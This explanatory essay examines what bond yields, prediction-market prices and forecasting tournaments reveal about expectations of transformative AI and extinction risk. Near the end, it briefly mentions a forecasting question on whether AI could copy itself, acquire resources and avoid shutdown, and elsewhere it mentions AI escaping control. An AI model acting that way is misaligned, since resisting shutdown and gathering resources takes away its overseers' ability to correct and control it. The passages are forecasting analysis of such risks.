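Even if opinion does change in time, the investor may not be able to hold her position until then. Suppose the real yield falls from 3% to 2% in the first year. Buying back the bonds would cost $137,000, and her broker would be holding only $103,000. The broker would make a margin call for the missing $34,000 and close her position at a loss if she couldn't pay. Rates can fall for many years, as they did between early 2010 and late 2021.

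Fees are also a problem for small investors. In early 2023, one found that a broker charged between 4% and 6.4% a year to lend shares in LTPZ, the fund of long inflation-linked bonds that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had suggested shorting. At 5%, our investor would pay about $27,000 over five years, almost half of her $59,000 gain, if other investors came to share her view in 2031. If they took until the end of 2035, she would pay about $52,000 over nine years, nearly all of the gain. Large institutions can borrow Treasuries much more cheaply.

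The post also mentioned a fund that bets against long-term Treasuries, with leverage that triples each day's gains and losses. Chow and colleagues calculated that the fund would return a "mouth-watering" 162% if rates rose by three percentage points. A commenter objected that 162% over ten years is only about 10% a year, roughly what shares had been returning. The same fund had lost about 85% over the previous decade. An investor who thought the two results equally likely would expect to earn only 3.3% a year.

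People who expect transformative AI usually have better investments available than a bet against bonds. Holmes, another forum commenter, thought that even a broad basket of shares might beat a bet against 30-year Treasuries, and that more targeted bets could return many times as much. If committed believers managed well under $100 billion, they could find better opportunities for far more money than they had, so little of it would reach the bond market.

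Chow, Halperin and Mazlish named two prominent investors as evidence that large investors already took AI seriously. Cathie Wood, a fund manager, expected human-level AI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the expectation of superintelligence by 2047. But both are known for buying technology companies, which supports Holmes's argument. The three economists also accept that AI shares may be a good investment for people who expect transformative AI.

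Professional bond traders rarely look that far ahead. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post who had traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that these markets don't price in events more than a year or two away, even events that everyone knows are coming. Another said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money. Pension funds do think decades ahead, but they buy long bonds to pay future pensions, and a manager would have a hard time justifying to the trustees a decision to sell them because no pensioners might be alive in 2045.

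Halperin has more faith in investors' foresight. On the Mercatus Center podcast, he discussed a Citrini essay that spread widely in February 2026. It was written as if from June 2028, after AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell around the time the essay came out, which Halperin took as a sign that investors try to predict 2, 5, 10 and even 20 years ahead. But the imagined collapse was only about two years away, so the episode fits the hedge-fund trader's account equally well.

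In principle, long-term information can reach prices even if traders have short horizons. A trader who will sell next year only has to predict what next year's buyers will think, and those buyers can do the same for the buyers after them. This process fails if none of these traders expects opinion to change soon.

People who took the advice in January 2023 have probably made money. At the end of 2022, when the 30-year real yield was 1.6%, an inflation-linked bond paying a single $100 in 30 years would have sold for about $62. By mid-August 2026, at a yield of about 3%, it would have cost around $46 after adjusting for inflation, so anyone who had shorted it would have gained 26% before interest and fees. But investors may still not expect transformative AI, since monetary policy and government deficits could also explain the rise in yields.

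### Would people prepare for doom?

Some critics think people facing possible extinction would plan for the future in which they survive, because nothing they do will matter otherwise. Similarly, card players who are losing often plan as if the next card will be the one they need.

They gave the example of a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. Someone offers her $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. On average she gives up only $750,000, so the deal seems to be worth $250,000 to her. Most people would still refuse, because if the world ends, she has had only one day to enjoy the $1 million, and if it doesn't, she is $500,000 poorer.

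This is convincing for a single day but much less so for several years, as another example from the same discussion shows. A saver has $5 million to last her 50 years and plans to spend $100,000 a year. She then learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. If savings earn no interest and doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for the next five years and $91,000 a year after that.

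So she should nearly double her spending. But the new plan benefits her only as much as a 3% increase in each year's spending would, and she may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. This is a problem for the interest-rate test. If savers all followed the best plan, a five-year loan would have to pay about 15% a year, doubling their money, to stop them from bringing their spending forward. But if they all kept their old plans, rates wouldn't rise at all, and each saver would lose very little.

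The Cuban missile crisis provides some evidence that investors plan for disasters they can survive. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to Soviet missiles. Selling those shares to buy others makes sense only if you expect that you and the stock market would survive a war.

Investors also have little reason to find out exactly how likely extinction is. A reader of a companion post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that funds pay analysts to pick better shares, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. A 30-year bond is worth about 9% less if the chance of extinction before it repays is 10% rather than 1%, but changes in yields often move its price that much for other reasons, so an analyst who got the probability right could never prove it. The incentive is stronger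 for large risks. At a 50% chance of extinction, the bond would be worth about half as much as at 1%, and a fund that expected other investors to notice would pay well for that information.

### Lithium and COVID-19

Chow and colleagues' best example of market prices reflecting information the public lacked is the hydrogen bomb. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, concluded from the jump in lithium producers' shares after the 1954 tests that the bomb used lithium. He circulated a paper about this within RAND until its leaders, who apparently knew he was right, suppressed it.

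The story is striking, but people retell it because the market was right. The conditions were also much more favourable than they are for AI. Anyone who knew or guessed that the government needed lithium could buy the shares and expect to profit once the orders came in, probably within a few years. A lithium producer is tiny compared with the Treasury market, so a few buyers could move its share price. The bet also paid off without anyone using the bomb in a war.

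COVID-19 is a better comparison because the relevant information was public. A post on the same forum argued for concern on 26 January 2020, and by 6 February one commenter and her housemates were discussing what they would need if they couldn't leave the house for weeks. US shares reached record highs in mid-February, began to fall around 20 February, and lost about a third of their value in a month.

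Commenters on Chow and colleagues' post disagreed about whether investors had reacted slowly. Some thought investors had been complacent for weeks, and a few investors made large profits from options that paid off when shares fell. Others pointed out that 21 February was the first day at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors had reacted as soon as they had evidence of international spread. Well-informed amateurs weren't all alarmed either. In a mid-January forecasting tournament, only one participant thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill 10,000 people.

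It isn't even clear that February's share prices were too high. Shares rose about 70% in the year after the crash, to about 16% above their previous peak. Someone who had foreseen the pandemic would also have needed to foresee how governments and central banks would respond, and their response mattered even more for interest rates than for shares.

At worst, then, investors reacted to COVID-19 a few weeks late, even though it was a familiar kind of danger, case counts arrived daily, and they could have profited within a month. A similar delay wouldn't matter much if AI transformed the economy over several years, because real rates would still rise long before the change was complete. But if the first undeniable evidence of a lethal AI came only a month before human extinction, and investors reacted as they did to COVID-19, stock prices might stay at record highs for most of that month.

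## What does a prediction-market price on AI mean?

A bond yield responds to everything that moves interest rates, but a prediction-market contract covers one event with one deadline. News reports usually treat the contract's price as the probability of the event. This works fairly well for a football match this weekend, less well for a contract on AI in 2030, and not at all for a contract on human extinction.

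### From beliefs to a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system passes a named test, and traders disagree about the chance. The price then depends on how much each of them stakes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start with traders who get the same satisfaction from each doubling of their wealth, which is the γ = 1 case of the rate equation. At a price of p, a trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q will buy

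x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts. At 20 cents, someone with $1,000 who thinks the chance is 35% buys about 940 contracts for $190. Someone equally rich who thinks it is 5% sells the same number, so the market balances at 20 cents, the average of their beliefs. If the first trader had $3,000, the price would be 27.5 cents.

In this model, the price is the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. It matches the true probability only if their errors cancel out, which is doubtful when they all read the same experts.

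The economist Charles Manski had prompted this work by asking why anyone should read a price as a probability. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005) considers traders who don't mind risk and stake their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose a Yes contract costs p and a No contract costs 1 − p. If a share b of the money goes on Yes, it buys b/p contracts, and the rest buys (1 − b)/(1 − p) contracts on No. Every Yes needs a matching No, so b must equal p. In this model, a price of 20 cents shows only that 20% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 20%.

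At a price p of 20%, traders' average belief could be anywhere between p² (4%) and 2p − p² (36%). It would be near 4% if four-fifths of traders were sure the event wouldn't happen and the rest thought the chance was barely over 20%. It would be near 36% if a fifth were certain it would happen and the rest thought the chance was just under 20%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this a worst case. When they simulated traders whose beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief unless the traders were indifferent to risk. They also found that market prices for American football games were close to the average estimate in a free contest, in which an average of 1,320 people estimated each team's chance of winning a game. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replies to Manski more bluntly that nobody had said the price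 was the average belief, and that supporters of prediction markets only say that prices predict well.

Neither reply helps much with AI. Prediction markets have no record of accurate prices on transformative AI, so the case for trusting the price has to rest on theory. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that the theory is weakest when beliefs are widely spread, especially if they split into two groups, and when the price is close to $0 or $1.

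If 15% of the money belongs to people who put the chance of some AI disaster at 60%, and the rest to people who put it at 1%, the average belief, weighted by money, is just under 10%. The price would be about 10 cents if these people traded like the first set of traders described above, and 15 cents if they traded like Manski's.

### What a dollar will be worth

Both models assume that the event affects traders only through their bets. This is reasonable for a football game, but transformative AI could change how much traders need the money.

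Suppose all traders agree that the probability is q, and a dollar is worth m times as much to them if the event happens as it is if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, the price will be

p = qm / (qm + 1 − q).

If m is 1, the price equals the probability. But after ten years of 30% growth, an extra dollar might be worth only a fourteenth as much. A contract on that outcome would then cost 7 cents even if everyone thought it had a 50% chance. If traders instead expected AI to take their jobs and make an extra dollar worth twice as much to them, they would buy Yes as insurance, and the price would be 67 cents for the same 50% chance.

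This is unlikely to matter for a contract on next month's best chatbot, but it could matter a great deal for one on AI doing most human work. No one could tell from the price alone whether traders were hopeful or frightened.

### The cost of waiting

Traders could have earned a return elsewhere on the money they tie up in a contract. Say that return is r a year and the contract pays in T years. A contract with a true probability q of paying $1 is worth q × e^(−rT) today, so nobody profits by buying Yes at more than that. A trader who thinks the price p is too high can buy No for 1 − p, but this is worth only (1 − q) × e^(−rT). So neither side profits by holding a contract to the end while the price lies between

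q × e^(−rT) and 1 − (1 − q) × e^(−rT).

If an event four years away has a 1% chance of happening, and bonds return 5% a year, roughly what US government bonds paid in autumn 2026, then at any price from 0.8 to 19 cents, traders can't expect to beat bonds by buying either Yes or No. At 15 cents, a Yes contract costs fifteen times its expected payout. But a trader who buys No for 85 cents will probably collect $1 in four years, when the same 85 cents in bonds would have grown to $1.04.

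Some exchanges reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, began doing so in 2024. Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain, followed in 2025 for selected long-dated contracts. Both started at about 4% a year. If traders could earn 5% elsewhere, interest at that rate leaves them only about one percentage point worse off, which narrows the band considerably:

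| Years until payment | Band with no interest (cents) | Band with 4% interest (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 to 5.8 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 19 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 to 40 | 0.9 to 10 |
| 24 | 0.3 to 70 | 0.8 to 22 |

The true probability in these examples is 1%. Almost all of the room for error is above that, so the price of an unlikely disaster can overstate how likely traders think it is. For likely events, the price will probably be too low. If the true chance is 90%, payment is four years away and the market pays no interest on traders' money, they have no financial reason to correct a price between 74 and 92 cents.

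A trader can sell early if the price moves towards the truth. But then the trade depends on other people changing their minds in time, which is also the weakness of betting against bonds.

### Long shots cost too much

Unlikely outcomes are overpriced even when buyers have only days to wait. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts between 2021 and April 2025. They used prices from the last ten days before each market closed and excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. Contracts with higher prices won more often, so prices were informative overall. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. At that rate, a 5-cent contract wins only about 2% of the time. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

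Ten days of interest on a dollar at 5% is about a seventh of a cent, so lost interest can't explain this pattern. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced it with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. They found the pattern in every fifth of the market by trading volume, including the busiest. It seemed weaker in early 2025 than in the previous two years.

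On Kalshi, traders who accepted an existing offer lost an average of 31% per contract, compared with 10% for those who posted an offer and waited. Fees take up a larger share of the price of cheap contracts, since a one-cent fee would be 20% of the price of a 5-cent contract but about 1% of the price of a 95-cent one. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants* shows that taking the fee out of winnings can move the price away from the probability. Charging both sides equally avoids this.

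For contracts with longer to run, the best evidence comes from Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimated a slope b that links prices to how often events really happened:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)).

If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, the price equals the probability. When b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before trading ended. At a slope of 1.32, a 10-cent price corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Political contracts more than a month from the end had a slope of 1.73, at which the same price would correspond to about 2%.

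The same correction is hard to apply to AI prices because none of the six subjects in Le's Kalshi data is technology. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents, where a contract on an AI catastrophe might well trade. The slopes for more than a month ahead range from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, so the corrected price would depend largely on which subject's slope was used.

Prices can be biased and still beat other forecasts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the exchanges with models based on opinion polls. In the presidential race, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every poll-based one. The two exchanges also did best in each of seven states, with Brier penalties between 0.084 and 0.281, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But states tend to swing together, so this is closer to one test than seven.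 The markets did less well on the House of Representatives. Someone who bet on control of the chamber using probabilities from the polling site FiveThirtyEight would have made 32 cents per dollar on Kalshi and 40 on Polymarket. Contracts on individual House districts, which ran for only six days on Kalshi and attracted little money, were also less accurate.

Most long-dated AI contracts resemble the House districts in how little money they attract, but they run for years.

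### What traders can bet on

The AI contracts on offer in 2026 mostly concern products, companies and announcements. These were among them:

| Contract | Exchange | Last date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 31 December 2026 | 16 cents (April) |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027, 2028 or 2030 | Kalshi | End of 2026, 2027 or 2029 | 15, 26 and 44 cents (April) |
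| US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | 31 December 2026 | 27 cents (April) |
| Anthropic's IPO values it at $1.5–1.75 trillion | Polymarket | 31 December 2027 | 66 cents (November) |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Neither exchange defines it in these contracts. Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI, according to *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. The page also lists "a consensus of credible reporting" as a further source. Kalshi's contract also depends on an announcement by OpenAI, according to the terms reproduced in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI*, a page from the crypto wallet Solflare.

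These contracts are therefore bets on what a company will say. OpenAI might announce AGI for commercial reasons before most experts would agree, or build it without calling it AGI. If another company builds it first, the contract could pay nothing.

Little money backs the prices. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged about $78,000 on the Polymarket contract, and only about $9,000 in offers was open. The previous year's version drew 1,000 traders and $358,000, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Near the end, that contract's Yes shares traded at a tenth of a cent. Short-term questions draw far more money. In December 2025, The Information reported that bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. That week, traders gave the company an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026.

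By April, that chance was 15% or 16%, although several months had passed without an announcement. Traders may have become more optimistic about OpenAI's progress, or the price may have drifted within a range where nobody could profit much by correcting it.

Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2030 traded at 44 cents with about 3.7 years to run. If traders could earn 5% elsewhere and got no interest on their positions, that price was consistent with a true probability from 33% to 53%. If their positions earned 4% interest, the range would narrow to between 42% and 46%. These ranges account only for the returns traders give up while they wait, not for other reasons a price can be wrong.

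Even the current price can be hard to pin down. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be* showed a 7% chance that the company would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Buying Yes cost 11.1 cents, and buying No cost 96.8 cents, which is equivalent to selling Yes for 3.2. The 7% was the midpoint of 3.2 and 11.1, and nobody could trade at that price. Anyone who thought the true chance was 4% or 10% had no profitable trade. A spread this wide is a particular problem for small risks, because it can be larger than the probability people want to measure.

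### Who decides whether it happened

Contracts with precise terms avoid most disputes, but they can measure something trivial. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* pays out on the company with the highest score on the Arena leaderboard at noon on 31 January 2026, with a particular setting switched off. If two companies tie, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins. The result has little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

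Contracts about AGI have the opposite problem. If OpenAI's chief executive told an interviewer that the company had "basically" built AGI, someone would have to decide whether that was an official announcement.

On Kalshi, a staff member decides how a contract settles, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Fortune (2026) describes a difficult case from the 2026 Super Bowl. Traders had bet more than $47.3 million on who would perform in the halftime show. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but it was unclear whether she sang. Kalshi called the case ambiguous and settled at the last traded price instead of choosing Yes or No. If it did that with an AGI contract, traders would be paid according to their own last forecast, and the contract would never test whether that forecast was right.

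Polymarket hands disputes to UMA, a system run by the holders of a crypto token. Someone proposes an outcome and others can challenge it. After a second challenge, the token holders vote, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* describes a contract on whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by the end of May. Traders challenged two proposals to settle it as No, so it went to a vote. Whether a company sold something is a much simpler question than whether it has built AGI. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that some of the voters hold positions in the markets they rule on.

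Traders who expect a dispute will price it in. A 15-cent price could mean a 10% chance of a clear announcement and a 10% chance of a vague one that voters are as likely to accept as reject.

### Betting on extinction

None of the contracts in the table pays out if AI kills everyone, and listing one wouldn't help measure that risk. If a contract paid $1 for human extinction caused by AI within four years, no buyer of the Yes side would be alive to collect. The Yes side would be worth nothing to someone who planned to hold it until it resolved, whether they thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 90%. In the formula for what a dollar will be worth, m is zero, so the price is also zero.

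The No side is just as uninformative. It pays $1 in every future in which the buyer is alive, exactly as a safe bond would, so the buyer compares only their returns. No is the better investment if it costs less than e^(−rT), or 82 cents at 5% interest over four years. The price of Yes can therefore be anywhere from zero to 18 cents before anyone has a reason to correct it, and this range doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. Fear of extinction could still change r, the return people want for lending, but then the information comes from the bond market.

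People might still buy Yes to make a point, or hoping to sell it to someone more frightened. A price above zero would reflect how common such buyers were.

Forecasting platforms have the same problem even when no money is at stake. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of extinction and reports 20% gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 if humanity survives, while reporting zero brings no penalty. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score either forecast. The scoring rule therefore gives forecasters no incentive to report 20%, though an honest one may do so anyway.

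### Paying the pessimist first

People have proposed several ways to bet on extinction despite this. In the simplest, the optimist pays immediately and the pessimist repays more later if the world still exists. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

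The bet is also a 13-year loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5%, so its two-to-one odds don't imply a 50% chance of extinction. If Caplan could have earned 3% after inflation elsewhere, $200 in 2030 was worth $136 to him in 2017, and the bet was worthwhile as long as he thought the chance of extinction was below 27%. If he could have earned 5%, he had to think it was below 6%. Someone paying 20% on a credit card would have wanted the other side of the bet even if they saw no risk from AI.

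A bet like this shows that two people disagree, but the odds don't give a probability unless we know what each of them could earn or borrow elsewhere. The bet would also be hard to turn into a market. Exchanges hold both sides' money until a contract settles so the winner can be sure of payment, but the pessimist needs to spend the money before then. Without a deposit, the optimist has to trust someone who expects never to have to repay, and will want better odds for that risk.

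### Betting on something smaller

Another approach is to bet on a disaster that leaves people alive to collect, such as an AI-caused accident or attack that kills a million people. The price could then feed into an estimate of extinction risk:

chance of extinction = (chance of the smaller disaster × chance that extinction follows) + chance of extinction without a smaller disaster first.

A market can supply only the first number. If the contract costs 5 cents and we read that as a 5% probability, the part in brackets is 0.05% if extinction follows one such disaster in a hundred, and 2.5% if it follows half of them. People who disagree about AI risk disagree mainly about that fraction. A smaller disaster might even make extinction less likely, if it frightened governments into acting. The last term, which the market also can't supply, is the most important one for people who expect a sudden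 catastrophe.

The 5-cent price is itself suspect, because cheap contracts on Kalshi cost far more than they are worth. Contracts that require several things to happen may be even more overpriced. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that bets on several games at once cost more than the prices of the separate bets implied. The excess grew with the number of games, even when the separate prices were accurate. If people trading AI contracts behave like sports bettors, the price of a single contract on AGI arriving, escaping control and killing a million people would imply too high a probability.

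Contracts on milder precursors, such as a law on AI safety or a high score on a test of hacking ability, are easier to settle and settle sooner. They are useful for checking specific forecasts, since someone who bet on rapid progress in hacking and lost would have reason to reconsider. But two people can agree on the odds of every such precursor and still disagree sharply about extinction, if one thinks a capable AI will be easy to control and the other doesn't.

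### Predicting another panel

The remaining proposal, reciprocal scoring, rates forecasters without using the event's outcome. Organisers set up two panels and score each forecaster on how closely they predict the other panel's median answer, so the scores are available within weeks. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed the method in 2021. They tested it on questions that later had answers, and forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes.

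The idea is that if the other panel is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to find the truth too. This gives forecasters a reason to study the arguments and then report a nonzero probability of extinction.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another panel's answers works only if the truth is what the panels are most likely to agree on. Suppose a forecaster concludes from the evidence that the risk is 10%, but knows that most people on the other panel consider such fears silly and will say 0.1%. The forecaster will then score best by answering 0.1%. If the other panel had spent years reading about AI catastrophe, the best-scoring answer might be 20%. In both cases, the forecaster earns a good score by reproducing the other panel's bias. The experiment on questions with known answers can't rule this out for AI, because forecasters have had a lifetime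 of feedback on ordinary questions but none on extinction.

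## How do market and forecaster probabilities compare with funded researchers' estimates?

In April 2026, Kalshi's traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2028 at about 26%. In November, six people at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually every task by the same date. The forecasts cover different events, since a company can announce AGI without having built it, and the researchers made theirs seven months later, after new evidence had changed their minds. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that people with money at stake expect less from AI than people with grants.

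Most comparisons between markets and researchers have flaws like these. Forecasting tournaments allow cleaner comparisons because the organisers ask everyone the same question in the same words. In a large tournament in 2022, AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts of AI progress have since proved more accurate than the superforecasters', but that is weak evidence about which group is right on extinction.

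### When will general AI arrive?

The AI Futures Project gets all its money from donations and grants, according to the wiki entry *AI Futures Project*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimate of 35% to 65% is for a higher standard, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

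Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They also extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. Their methods gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The table compares their forecast with market prices and with forecasts on a 2022 tournament question, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The tournament figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

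| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Polymarket | April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2026 | 16% |
| Kalshi | April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2027 | 26% |
| Kalshi | April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2029 | 44% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI exists | 2030 | 1% |
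| Tournament experts | 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI exists | 2030 | 9% |

The AI Futures Project's forecast and Kalshi's 26% have the same deadline but little else in common. Kalshi's contract is about OpenAI, for example, so Anthropic's AI could overtake every human expert without the contract paying out. The new evidence in November was about Anthropic.

The seven months between them also matter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the April median forecast for the automation of coding by Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures authors. Automating coding is easier than beating top experts at everything, so he must have given the harder milestone less than a 50% chance before 2028. Kalshi's 26% may not have been below his own figure. In August he still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even the most aggressive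 version of the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report three months later.

A market price also reflects the chance that governments or companies will slow AI down. The prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 leaves that chance out. Suppose such a researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The probability to compare with a market price would then be 48% (80% of 60%).

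The Bostrom question resembles Kalshi's contract for the end of 2029 because both depend on someone's declaration. But traders in April 2026 had seen about three and a half more years of progress than the tournament's forecasters, which probably explains most of the difference between the traders' 44% and the forecasters' 1% or 9%.

Unpaid crowds sometimes expect advanced AI sooner than philanthropies' own forecasters do. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. By late 2023, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because human-level AI may be an easier milestone and the crowd had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 by then.

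Forecasts that match researchers' questions more closely may soon be easy to get. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, with tricky rules for settling them. AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and anyone could ask them about the exact event a researcher has forecast. Nobody yet knows how much of that accuracy carries over to less ordinary questions.

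### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and asked them 172 questions. (One of the institute's later posts swaps the two group sizes, but 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction.)

Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written arguments in teams. They were paid for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For events after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Because the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the institute moved its questions about natural and engineered pathogens to a separate survey.

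The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report these median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

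Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters on other dangers too, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

Only 29 AI experts gave an extinction forecast, and they weren't a random sample of the field. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. That may be so, but the machine learning researchers in the broader survey that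 year gave a median estimate of 10% on a question that also counted permanent disempowerment.

The wording of the question may affect estimates more than the choice of participants. The institute also surveyed the public, and when it asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. People who are asked for a percentage may feel that 1% is already tiny. An institute employee said that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but that experts with settled views and superforecasters fluent in probability should be less prone to it. Even a much weaker effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates.

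People who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though that expert group had only five members. This would favour the lower estimates if skill at predicting other people carried over to predicting AI. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and superforecasters are a fairly small group who often discuss their forecasts with each other.

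### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers hoped that each side would learn from the other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side. The organisers think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no result will embarrass them for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

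Some participants had more mundane explanations. One remembered waiting over a week for replies and forgetting the argument by the time they came. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the 11 concerned participants typically spent 31. Open Philanthropy funded the project and its staff helped find the concerned participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on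 AI Risk*.

Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them credited outside events, namely the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

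Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. Different expectations about the arrival of powerful AI don't explain much of it either, because the sceptics gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the concerned group 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains.

Participants also searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

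The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast change will come once AI is powerful. The sceptics also took the risk seriously, and one of them called a 1% risk high.

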